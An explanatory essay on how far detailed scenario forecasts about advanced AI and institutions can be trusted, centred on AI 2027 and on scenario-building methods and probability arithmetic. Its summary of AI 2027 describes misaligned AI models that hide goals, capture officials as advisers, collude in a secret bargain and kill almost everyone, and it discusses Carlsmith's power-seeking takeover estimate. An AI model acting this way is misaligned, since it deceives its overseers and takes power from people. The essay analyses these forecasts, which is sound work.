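# How reliable are detailed scenario forecasts about advanced AI's effects on institutions?

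## What scenario forecasts about AI and institutions say

A scenario describes a course of future events, whether or not its author thinks it likely. In recent years, researchers and forecasters have written scenarios about superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many of the events in these scenarios involve institutions. For example, a president receives a briefing, a legislature issues subpoenas, or a newspaper prints a leaked memo, each on a stated date. An institutional claim is a prediction of this kind, about what a government, legislature, court, party or news outlet will do or what will happen to it.

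The best-known example, *AI 2027* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, follows a fictional American AI company from mid-2025 to the point where AI systems control the world. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster, and Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the team's drafts to make them more engaging. The scenario contains dozens of dated predictions about two governments. How much to trust these predictions, compared with a general claim that AI will strain governments, depends first on what kind of document they come from.

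### Three kinds of document

*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, meaning a detailed, dated account that its authors offer as their best guess at what will happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their goal is "predictive accuracy" and that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right, but also that they are depicting "one of many possible futures". These statements are compatible because the team meant only some parts of the scenario as most likely. In Filan's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team had tried to state its most likely view on the large points, such as how far the government gets involved and whether the AIs end up with goals of their own. The team then added details it knew were individually unlikely, because it thought working through specifics was worth the loss in likelihood.

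The year in the title was the authors' modal year, the one in which they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can, was most likely to arrive. They explained in a November 2025 note that their medians, the years by which they gave AGI an even chance of existing, were somewhat later. Alexander had already told readers of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* to think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that moves faster than about four in five of the futures the team had in mind.

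Scenario planning has another purpose, which is to test a decision against several contrasting scenarios. Planners usually don't assign these probabilities, and nobody counts it as an error when most of them fail to happen. It is useful to change one assumption and see what else changes. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo founded, would fit in such a set. It is a variant of *AI 2027* in which several companies compete closely instead of one leading, and one of them refrains from using a technique that would make its AI's reasoning unreadable, because it values its reputation for reliability. *AI 2027* is itself partly exploratory, as its story splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The race ending is what seemed most plausible to its authors, and the slowdown ending is what they considered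 the most likely way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point.

A recommendation can take the form of a scenario too. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which came out in July 2026, is in its authors' words "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) sets out the steps:

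- The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
- They trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them into data centres that the other side can inspect.
- They raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts.
- Around 2040, once they are very sure that the AIs are safe, they give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons.

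Alexander, who wrote that account, also explains that the exercise assumes America makes only good choices and every other country behaves as it plausibly would. *Plan A* therefore contains predictions, such as that China would accept the deal, but America's decision to propose one is a premise that the authors do not expect to come true. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, report that the team puts the chance of *Plan A* or something like it at 5–20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the individual authors' estimates range from 3% to 15%.

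### The institutional storyline of *AI 2027*

The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain and its Chinese rival is DeepCent, both fictional. OpenBrain trains a line of models that runs from Agent-1 to Agent-5. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. In the race ending, *AI 2027* contains these main claims about institutions:

1. Mid-2026: China's General Secretary, until then suspicious of software companies, begins to nationalise AI research. Over the next year the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent's lead, with a secure development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.
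2. Late 2026: The US Department of Defense quietly expands its direct contracts with OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. Bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration.
3. February 2027: OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to defence and security officials. The President decides against nationalising the company. Chinese agents then steal Agent-2's weights, and the President answers with cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage.
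4. August 2027: The White House draws up plans to hand rival American companies' data centres to OpenBrain if the US lead is in danger, and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty lead nowhere.
5. October 2027: A whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo with evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned, which means that it pursues goals other than those its developers tried to train into it. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.
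6. October 2027: The government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. It hears the case for taking Agent-4 out of use and votes 6–4 to carry on, with DeepCent two months behind.
7. December 2027 and 2028: Cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress consult Agent-5 for hours every day. Within months it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials, and in 2028 the armed forces speed up its deployment.
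8. 2029: Washington and Beijing agree to end their arms build-up and to replace both countries' AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1. The AIs on both sides are misaligned and have made the bargain with each other, so the successor inherits their goals.
9. 2030: Consensus-1, with government and media fully captured, kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

The two endings diverge at the committee's vote. In the slowdown ending, as Lifland summarised it to Filan, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and its systems turn out to share human goals while China's do not. The two countries then reach a similar deal. Even in this ending, according to Astral Codex Ten, successful alignment leaves power by default with a few dozen or so technology oligarchs and members of the US executive branch.

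The mechanism in the seventh entry is deliberately mundane. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, trades favours between politicians and lobbies for its maker. *AI 2027* does not claim that a superintelligent AI could talk anyone into anything, and it includes a note that the plot would hold up even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The forecast about public information is also milder than a reader might expect. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots feed the backlash against AI in October 2027, but the massive disinformation that people had feared never arrives, and officials and the public become quicker to dismiss later warnings.

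Kokotajlo and colleagues say their forecast is substantially more grounded through the end of 2026 than after it. They think AI progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. Seven of the nine entries above fall after 2026.

### One claim at four levels of specificity

A structural claim is a general claim about incentives, pressures or end states that does not depend on one sequence of events. For example, "a rival close behind makes it harder for a government to slow down" could be true even if there were no theft, no leak and no committee. It differs from an entry in the list in its level of specificity, which is how many details (actor, date, mechanism, outcome) a claim specifies. The first entry, on China, can illustrate the range.

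| Level | Claim | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A government that fears falling behind in AI comes under pressure to centralise the work. | A pressure, with no particular actor or date |
| 2 | China's government will bring Chinese AI research under central control. | Actor and outcome |
| 3 | From mid-2026, China's government will bring AI research under central control by making companies share what they know. | Actor, outcome, date and mechanism |
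| 4 | In mid-2026 the General Secretary starts to nationalise AI research. Companies share their findings, and within a year the best researchers join a collective under one company. It already has almost 50% of China's AI computing power, and a zone at Tianwan receives over 80% of new chips. | All of these, plus a place, a leading company and two percentages |

Only the fourth row follows the text of *AI 2027*, and the other three are less detailed versions of it. If China centralised its research in 2029, the second row would be true and the last two false. If China felt the pressure to centralise but resisted it, the last three rows would be false, but the first could still be true. Two people can therefore disagree about whether *AI 2027* was right about China because one is thinking of the first row and the other of the fourth.

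### How forecasters keep score

Forecasters settle such arguments with a resolution criterion, a rule written in advance that defines what would count as a prediction coming true. The prediction in the second row of the table has none, so it is unclear whether a new ministry or a state loan would count as central control. A usable version might read, "By 31 December 2027, state bodies hold a majority stake in at least three of China's five largest AI developers."

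A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. To estimate the chance of nationalisation, a forecaster might collect past cases in which a government feared losing a technological race and count how many ended with the state taking over the industry. Deciding which cases are comparable is usually the hard part.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about seven in ten of them happen. Calibration takes less skill than it may seem to, because someone who always quotes an accurate base rate will be well calibrated without knowing anything about the case at hand.

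The Brier score measures calibration and knowledge of the particular case in a single number. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that Congress will subpoena the head of an AI company this year, and a 70% chance that it will pass a law to license AI models. Congress issues the subpoena but does not pass the law. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.7, their squares are 0.04 and 0.49, and the Brier score is the average of the squares, 0.265. Someone who answered 50% to both questions would have scored slightly better, at 0.25, though two questions are far too few to rank forecasters.

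*AI 2027* narrates its events as fact, without probabilities or rules for scoring them. Anyone who wants to score the October 2027 committee vote must first find a probability for it, then decide whether a 7–3 split would count as a match.

### Who has read these scenarios

Rodriguez and Cox write that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. Axios reports the same in *First look* (2026), a news story on the launch of *Plan A*. The first-hand evidence that Vance read it is his May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). Vance says there that he is worried about AI and has read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He does not name the paper, but Douthat's guest six days earlier, in *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), was Kokotajlo, who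 was there to discuss *AI 2027*, so it is fairly safe to assume that Vance meant that paper.

Vance had read *AI 2027* but did not adopt its outlook. He expected fairly slow change in jobs, and pointed out that there are more bank tellers now than when the cash machine appeared. He worried about teenagers forming attachments to chatbots and about a world without cybersecurity. When Douthat asked in an interview whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* has the same concern, though nothing in the interview shows that Vance got it from the scenario.

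Other readers have used the text as a source of questions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended it for that reason, but cautioned that "nobody has a crystal ball".

An official who believes the third entry of the storyline will want the leading company's servers secure against a foreign state by February 2027, while one who accepts only the structural claim that people will try to steal valuable model weights has reason to spend on security but no deadline. *Plan A* raises the stakes by asking two rival powers to put the world's supply of AI chips under joint inspection. It starts from a timeline much like that of *AI 2027*, so its case relies on the earlier forecast. Alexander acknowledges this in Astral Codex Ten, writing that if AI brings only a few clever innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

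## How scenarios are built

A scenario writer has to choose one story, or a handful, from an enormous number of possible ones. Planners and forecasters choose in at least five ways: intuitive logics, cross-impact analysis, morphological analysis, writing a single path period by period, and role-play. Only cross-impact analysis is designed to calculate probabilities, and all five depend on judgments that readers can't see in the finished story.

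### Intuitive logics

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes intuitive logics as the standard scenario method and traces it to Herman Kahn and Pierre Wack. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, an American research centre. Wack was an economist who led Shell's work on its business environment from 1971 to 1981.

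A team starts by listing driving forces, which are the political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental factors that will shape an organisation's surroundings. It then picks two that matter a great deal and have uncertain outcomes. Two possible outcomes for each make four combinations, and the team writes a story for every combination, explaining how one event would lead to the next. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) write in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that the stories usually leave out the organisation itself, so that its managers can ask how they would fare in each world.

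Wack's first scenarios, for Shell's French company, combined two uncertainties in this way. One was how much natural gas would be available, and the other was whether France would open up an oil market that favoured its national companies. Wack (1985) writes in *Scenarios* that the four resulting stories led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting" strategies. He later called such sets first-generation scenarios, which help people understand a situation but don't help them decide what to do about it.

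Wack separated what was still uncertain from what past events had already determined. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people downstream can know days ahead that a flood is coming. Wack looked for the same kind of certainty in the interests of the oil producers. Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so Iran would want higher prices more than higher output. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, which gave it a reason to leave oil in the ground. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the money, so at least one would hold back supply.

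In September 1972 Wack showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. The A family included an oil supply disruption, and the B family assumed that enough oil would somehow be available. By 1973 his team treated the disruption as certain, though not its date or size. Their reasoning about incentives held up, but the disruption came that autumn, about two years earlier than in the 1972 scenarios, which had tied it to a price negotiation due in 1975. Wack wrote this account of his own success twelve years later, but he acknowledges that at first no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

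Wack considered some of his six scenarios much more serious possibilities than others, although this kind of scenario building officially doesn't involve probability. *The Use of Scenarios*, an early Hudson Institute text, states that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device". Wright and colleagues contrast intuitive logics, which explores the limits of the possible, with two schools that look for the most probable scenarios (the French *La Prospective* and an American method called probabilistic modified trends). Wack, however, thought the A family was likelier, and he wrote much of the B family to show managers how implausible their optimism was. In one B story, which he called "three miracles", the oil industry would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, when Shell's own exploration staff gave each province a 30% chance.

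Scenario teams also use judgment to choose which stories to include, because a story counts as plausible only if the group agrees that it is. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by González and Heracleous of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team wrote scenarios that took account of emerging commercial and foreign space capabilities. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, though SpaceX went on to fly NASA astronauts to orbit in 2020. At a retreat in 2006, the leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, organised around destinations in space as the centre's strategies had always been.

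A set of this kind is therefore decent evidence of what an informed group thought possible and of how its members believed one thing leads to another. A future's absence from the set is very weak evidence about how likely it is. Outsiders also often can't check the choices behind a set. In another study that Chermack and colleagues summarise, Wade and colleagues examined the published climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies and found that most gave little detail on how they had built them.

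### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer invented cross-impact analysis in 1966 to see whether a forecast could be based on people's views about how future events affect one another. Their first version was a card game that an aluminium company gave away as a promotion. Each card named a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened, and if it did, they turned the card over to see how the chances of other events changed.

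*Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes the working version of the method. Experts list events, usually between 10 and 40, and give each one a probability. Then, for every pair of events, they estimate how likely each becomes if the other occurs. This takes n² − n estimates for n events, so 10 events need 90 and 40 need 1,560.

Gordon's example has two unnamed events with probabilities of 50% and 60%. Suppose that the first is a congressional subpoena to the head of an AI company, and the second is a newspaper story based on a leaked safety memo. Out of 100 imagined futures, 50 contain the subpoena and 60 contain the leak. At least 10 futures must then contain both, and at most 50 can. Among the 60 futures with a leak, the share with a subpoena therefore lies between 10/60 and 50/60, or between 17% and 83%. Writing A for the subpoena and B for the leak, the general rule is:

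(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

An expert who gives a leak a 60% chance and a subpoena a lower one contradicts herself if she also believes that a leak would make a subpoena certain. She can resolve this by giving up that belief or by raising the chance of a subpoena to at least 60%. Gordon regards what people learn from such corrections as one of the method's main benefits.

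Once the table is complete, a computer simulates the card game thousands of times. In each run, it picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether the event happens, adjusts the odds of all the others, and repeats these steps until it has decided every event. The share of runs in which an event occurs becomes its new probability. Each run also produces a list of which events happened and which didn't, which is a bare scenario.

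The check on pairs doesn't catch every contradiction, as Gordon's four-event illustration shows. Event 1 has a probability of 25% and event 2 has 40%. If event 2 occurs, event 1 rises to 60%, and if event 1 occurs, event 2 rises to 50%. Both revised probabilities fall within the permitted range, but the first implies that both events happen in 24% of futures (0.40 × 0.60), while the second implies 12.5% (0.25 × 0.50). The revised probabilities are consistent only if they describe causal effects whose strength depends on which event comes first, and in that case they are not ordinary conditional probabilities.

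Later researchers dealt with this in different ways. In *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, Roponen and Salo (2023) describe one family of methods that drops probabilities and only grades how strongly factors influence each other. They point out that most cross-impact methods give no probability for a scenario as a whole. Part of the difficulty is the number of scenarios. Eleven factors with three possible outcomes each produce 177,147 of them, and a simulation would need a huge number of runs to estimate how likely the rare ones are. In Roponen and Salo's own method, experts estimate how many times likelier one outcome becomes when another occurs. An optimisation procedure then assigns a probability to every scenario, even when some of the estimates conflict. They tried the method on the military uses of 3D printing, for the Finnish Defence Forces.

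Cross-impact analysis produces consistent scenarios, which the intuitive-logics method cannot guarantee. The scenarios are only as accurate as the opinions used to build them. The choice of events matters just as much, because an influence left off the list cannot affect any of the runs. Readers of a cross-impact study can reasonably ask for the list and the table and dispute single entries, which few other kinds of scenario allow.

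### Morphological analysis

In morphological analysis, researchers list every combination of answers to a few basic questions and remove the combinations that make no sense. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this method between August 2024 and April 2025 to build a set of AI scenarios for policymakers.

Its team first listed 25 factors that could change important decisions, then cut them to nine that it considered reasonably independent of each other. It turned each into a yes/no question with a definition:

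- Can AI agents reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps?
- Can AI make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster?
- Do safeguards prevent large-scale misuse?
- Is there a method that keeps AI systems to their developers' goals even when humans can no longer check the work ("scalable alignment")?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?
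- Is any one developer at least a year ahead of all its competitors?
- Are the weights of a very large model free for anyone to download?
- Have the American and Chinese governments both launched big projects to beat each other to decisive AI?
- Have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed binding limits on AI development?

Nine questions with two answers each give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The Centre lists four exclusions.

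| Combination struck out | Reason given | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | 512 |
| A US–China race without automated AI research | AI would not become a security priority without the gains from it | 384 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, with no agreement | The two cannot both hold while companies lead development | 336 |
| Neither scalable alignment nor automated AI research | Misalignment matters less when AI is less capable | 280 |
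| Downloadable powerful models without large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policy | 210 |

The first exclusion fixes two of the nine answers, so it removes a quarter of the 512 combinations, or 128. The second fixes three, so it covers an eighth, or 64. The first exclusion had already removed 16 of those, so the second removes 48 more and leaves 336. The last two exclusions leave 210.

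The first exclusion relies on a forecast that the US and Chinese governments won't race each other until AI has made AI research three times faster. In *AI 2027*, China's leader begins to nationalise the industry in mid-2026. Earlier that year in the story, according to Lifland's summary for Filan, AI is making software progress only about 1.5 times faster. If the governments started racing at that point and AI research then stalled before reaching the threefold threshold, the result would be one of the 128 combinations that the Centre excluded.

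Read literally, the second exclusion deletes every future that has no agreement and in which a Chinese company leads the world by a year, because an American developer that trails its Chinese rival is also "less than a year ahead" of it. The Centre for Future Generations probably didn't intend this, since it describes the US as at least a year ahead when explaining the rule, which is the opposite of its definition. The fourth exclusion has a similar slip. The printed coding removes the futures with misuse, but according to the text, the team kept them. Either version leaves 210 futures, but the set is different.

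The team used looser judgment to narrow hundreds of combinations to about ten stories. It first asked which broad situations a policymaker must not overlook. One was a dangerous contest between the US and China, with automated research, a narrow American lead and no treaty. The team then asked whether changing another answer, such as the one on downloadable models, would alter the decisions a government faced. If not, it merged that variation into another story. Comments from about twenty outside experts on the drafts also changed the plots. For example, the arms-race story originally ended in open conflict, but the team added a second ending after reviewers argued that the rivals might settle into a long standoff.

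The final set has five storylines with two endings each:

- *Plateau*, in which progress stalls
- *Big AI*, in which a few companies advance steadily
- *Diplomacy*, in which an AI incident slows everyone down
- *Arms Race*
- *Take-off*, in which AI research becomes fully automatic and superintelligence follows

The Centre considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided not to. War is one ending in ten, but that doesn't mean it has a 10% chance of happening. A future missing from the set isn't necessarily improbable either. For example, the Centre left out a future with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It writes that it did so because misuse cases were more useful to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely". The nine questions also leave out public opinion. The team had defined a public backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens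 wanting to shut AI progress down, but set it aside because they saw it as a cause of other factors on the list. Voters can still appear in the stories, but the method doesn't require the writers to consider what would happen with and without a backlash.

The Centre for Future Generations consulted both Kokotajlo and Lifland, and it used the computing projections from *AI 2027* as a rough ceiling for its own. The two projects are therefore not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were.

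### A single path, written period by period

Kokotajlo's team wrote its scenario one period at a time, in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When it reached an ending, it scrapped the draft and started again. Lifland told Filan that he wrote the first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo.

Writing in order has a real advantage, because each month has to follow from the one before and gaps in the reasoning show up quickly. It also makes early choices expensive to change. That matters for the research supplements, a set of forecasts published beside the story, which can give the impression that the team calculated the numbers first and then dramatised them. Lifland's account is more mixed:

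- **Computing power.** The team made this forecast early and carried it straight into the story. Adjusting the figures later was easy and seldom affected the plot.
- **The AIs' goals.** Nobody knew what these would be, so the team wrote down several hypotheses and used the one it found most likely. Lifland recalled giving that one a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.
- **Timelines and takeoff.** The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast superintelligence would follow, mostly came later. Moving the story to 2028 or 2029, or making the takeoff twice as slow, would have meant so much rewriting that the team changed little. The takeoff forecast helped to space out the milestones. Apart from that, Lifland said, these forecasts were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

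The supporting forecast therefore had less influence on the scenario's date, its best-known feature, than on any other part of it. The story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but by publication his median had moved later and the story's timeline hadn't changed. This doesn't make the timelines forecast wrong, since an argument written down afterwards can still be good. But the story and the forecast both present one team's opinion, so they aren't separate evidence for 2027. The graphs that accompany the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios aren't separate evidence either, because the Centre draws its yearly estimates of computing power and research automation largely from its storylines.

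A forecaster who follows a single path also has to decide how to treat unlikely events. One rule is to choose the most likely outcome at every step. Gordon reports that Turoff did something similar with cross-impact tables in 1972, letting every event with a probability of at least 50% happen and no others. Lifland explained to Filan why the team didn't want to do this. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. The rule then produces a story with no extraordinary events, because in any given month the most likely outcome is that none happens. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%.

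The team therefore included some events that it thought were individually unlikely, to make the overall amount of upheaval realistic. Lifland now thinks it probably should have included more. Readers can't tell from the text whether a theft or a leak is a specific prediction or a stand-in for the kind of thing that tends to happen. The same is true of the committee, the memo and the newspaper that prints it.

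Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first, and say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome. They then wanted to add a hopeful ending, partly because a single ending might make them look more certain than they were. They tried for some time to write one in which humanity had long enough to solve alignment even if it proved hard. Lifland said they couldn't make the geopolitics realistic, so they settled for a pause of a few months that happens to be enough. Their difficulty is some evidence about how governments would act, but it reflects what five well-informed people could imagine, and well-informed people can misjudge what is plausible, as managers at the Johnson Space Center did.

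### Role-played exercises

Role-play takes some of the choices away from the writer. In a tabletop exercise, each player takes a role, such as a president, the head of an AI company or the leader of a rival state. The players take turns deciding what to do, and an organiser works out the results. About 25 such exercises informed *AI 2027*, as did comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The scenario's introduction doesn't link events to particular exercises, so it is hard to know whether the committee's 6–4 vote, for example, came from players or from a writer.

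The case for role-play is that a single author writing every part tends to have each government do what the plot needs. Players care only about their own side, and they may refuse a treaty or ignore a warning that the author expected them to act on. Wright and colleagues cite Green and Armstrong (2011), which found that acting out other people's roles led to consistently better decisions than merely thinking about those roles, even when the players knew little about the people they represented. This is a reason to prefer role-play to thinking through each side's choices alone, but it doesn't make a game's outcome probable. If 20 out of 25 games ended in a race, that 80% would describe games played under the organisers' assumptions about how fast AI improves and how much each government knows.

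Some of the evidence for related group methods is weaker than it first appears. In a 1989 experiment by Schweiger and colleagues, also reported by Wright and colleagues, groups that used formal opposition, such as a devil's advocate, received higher ratings for decision quality than groups that sought consensus. The participants gave these ratings themselves, and although they could judge how thorough the discussion had felt, they couldn't know if its conclusions would come true.

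Exercises about AI have a further bias, which Wright and colleagues have noticed in their own scenario workshops. Participants confuse power with interest, assuming that a prime minister will attend closely to a regional problem because she could do something about it, even when she would be busy with a global economic crisis. In a game about AI, the president has no other problems to handle, so such games probably exaggerate how early and how closely governments will follow the technology. *AI 2027*, whose President makes one decision after another about a single company's models, may have inherited some of this bias.

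Players acting as officials and executives can draw on what they know of such people. Whoever plays the AI has to guess what a system smarter than any human would do, with no past case to check the guess against. An exercise is therefore better evidence about how officials would act, such as voting to carry on when a rival is two months behind, than about how AIs would act, such as two misaligned AIs making a secret deal.

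## What added detail does to a forecast's probability

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, unless the detail was certain anyway, whichever method the writers use. This follows from the conjunction rule, which says that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. For example, every future in which Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause is also a future in which Congress issues subpoenas, so the two events together can't be more probable than the subpoenas alone.

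The chain rule gives the size of the drop. For three events it reads:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A scenario's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. If a scenario has twelve steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹², or about 7%. At 90% per step, it rises to about 28%. In both of these illustrative cases, a forecaster could be confident of each step and still expect at least one not to happen.

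### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the steps' current probabilities gives the probability of the whole scenario only if the steps are independent, meaning that news of one wouldn't change the odds of the others. Political events are seldom independent, so multiplying this way is a common mistake.

Here is another illustration with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI takes over most AI research by the end of 2027. Eleven political events might follow, such as a defence contract, an attempted theft or a congressional hearing. Each has a 95% chance if AI takes over the research and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and nothing else connects them. The probability that AI takes over the research and all eleven events follow is:

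0.3 × 0.95¹¹ ≈ 17%

Someone who ignores the connection would start from the overall chance of each event, which is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 42.5%. Multiplying those gives:

0.3 × 0.425¹¹ ≈ 0.002%

The second answer is too low by a factor of about 7,000. A shared cause can make a long story almost as likely as the cause itself, but no likelier, and 17% is still well below 30%.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that AI companies keep their progress secret, so outsiders see only the political events. Before any event happens, an outsider should give each one a 42.5% chance. After one event has occurred, the chance of the next rises to 70%, after two to 88%, and after three to 93%, because each event makes it more likely that the hidden cause is present. A reader who has seen three of a scenario's predictions come true may therefore have good reason to expect the fourth, but only if it depends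 on the same cause. A correct forecast of how well AI writes code is decent evidence for the same author's next forecast about coding, but much weaker evidence for a forecast of how ten people on a committee will vote.

### The dispute over multi-step estimates

People who estimate the risk from AI have argued about this arithmetic for years. The best-known worked example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. Carlsmith considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. He splits the argument into steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

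| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
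| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, but Carlsmith never treated that figure as precise. Trying low and high inputs gave him answers from about 1% to about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith regarded the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps. For example, researchers might build dangerous systems out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak. He also warned that people find it hard to imagine how their views would change if the early steps came true, and that they hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so each additional step tends to bias the result downward. But he thought the result might instead be too high, because the whole picture felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that visions of this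 type are generally wrong.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named the "multiple stage fallacy". *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his main example, the analyst Nate Silver's estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later primaries by his original view of Trump, instead of asking what he would think of Trump after watching him win the early ones. If so, Silver made the same mistake as an outsider who gives the fourth political event 42.5% when the first three have already happened. Kaufman also quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people favour middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push the estimate for almost anything towards zero by listing enough stages. Kaufman was not neutral, because Yudkowsky's "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" case was Kaufman's own breakdown of the odds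 that cryonics works.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied this criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"* (2021). He pointed out that anyone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Carlsmith had also written a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. The match is only weak reassurance, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions.

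Soares gave the three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. When he filled in the six-step version, he got 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he hadn't fully escaped the bias himself.

In his reply, published with Soares's comments, Carlsmith argued that some claims really are conjunctive and that a good breakdown should show this. His extreme example was a prediction that someone will win the lottery, then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought that over-specific forecasts of how a technology will develop over the next five years, made by people with no control over it, have a subtler form of the same problem. *AI 2027* fits that description fairly well. He contrasted such forecasts with a chief executive's detailed plan for her company, where the steps are connected because she can make sure they are all carried out. If some underlying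 factor connects the steps, Carlsmith would make it a premise and estimate it directly. But he saw little connection between how hard alignment is as a technical problem and how well society responds to it.

Soares is right that the multi-step format tends to lower the final probability. But his 1-in-2ⁿ argument doesn't show that Carlsmith's numbers are too low, because it describes someone who picks middling numbers without thinking much about the steps. Most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from the last two steps of the short version, where Soares gives 95% for each and Carlsmith gives 35% and 20%. That is a disagreement about AI, which no rule about multiplication can settle. Using fewer steps doesn't solve the problem either, because a short claim such as "AI takes control of governments" can depend on half a dozen unstated conditions.

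### Many routes to one outcome

A disjunction is a claim that at least one of several things will happen. Suppose there are eight ways for a government to gain control of its leading AI company, including nationalisation, emergency powers and a contract the company depends on. If each has a 15% chance and they are independent, the disjunction has a probability of 1 − 0.85⁸, or about 73%. A scenario that describes only nationalisation would probably be wrong about the route, even though the outcome it predicts is likely. This is one reason to think end states are easier to predict than paths.

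Kokotajlo described a real example in an interview, Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). In a scenario published in 2021, he had predicted that useful AI agents would appear in 2025, after developers trained language models on games such as Diplomacy. The agents appeared, but developers had trained them on mathematics, coding and web research.

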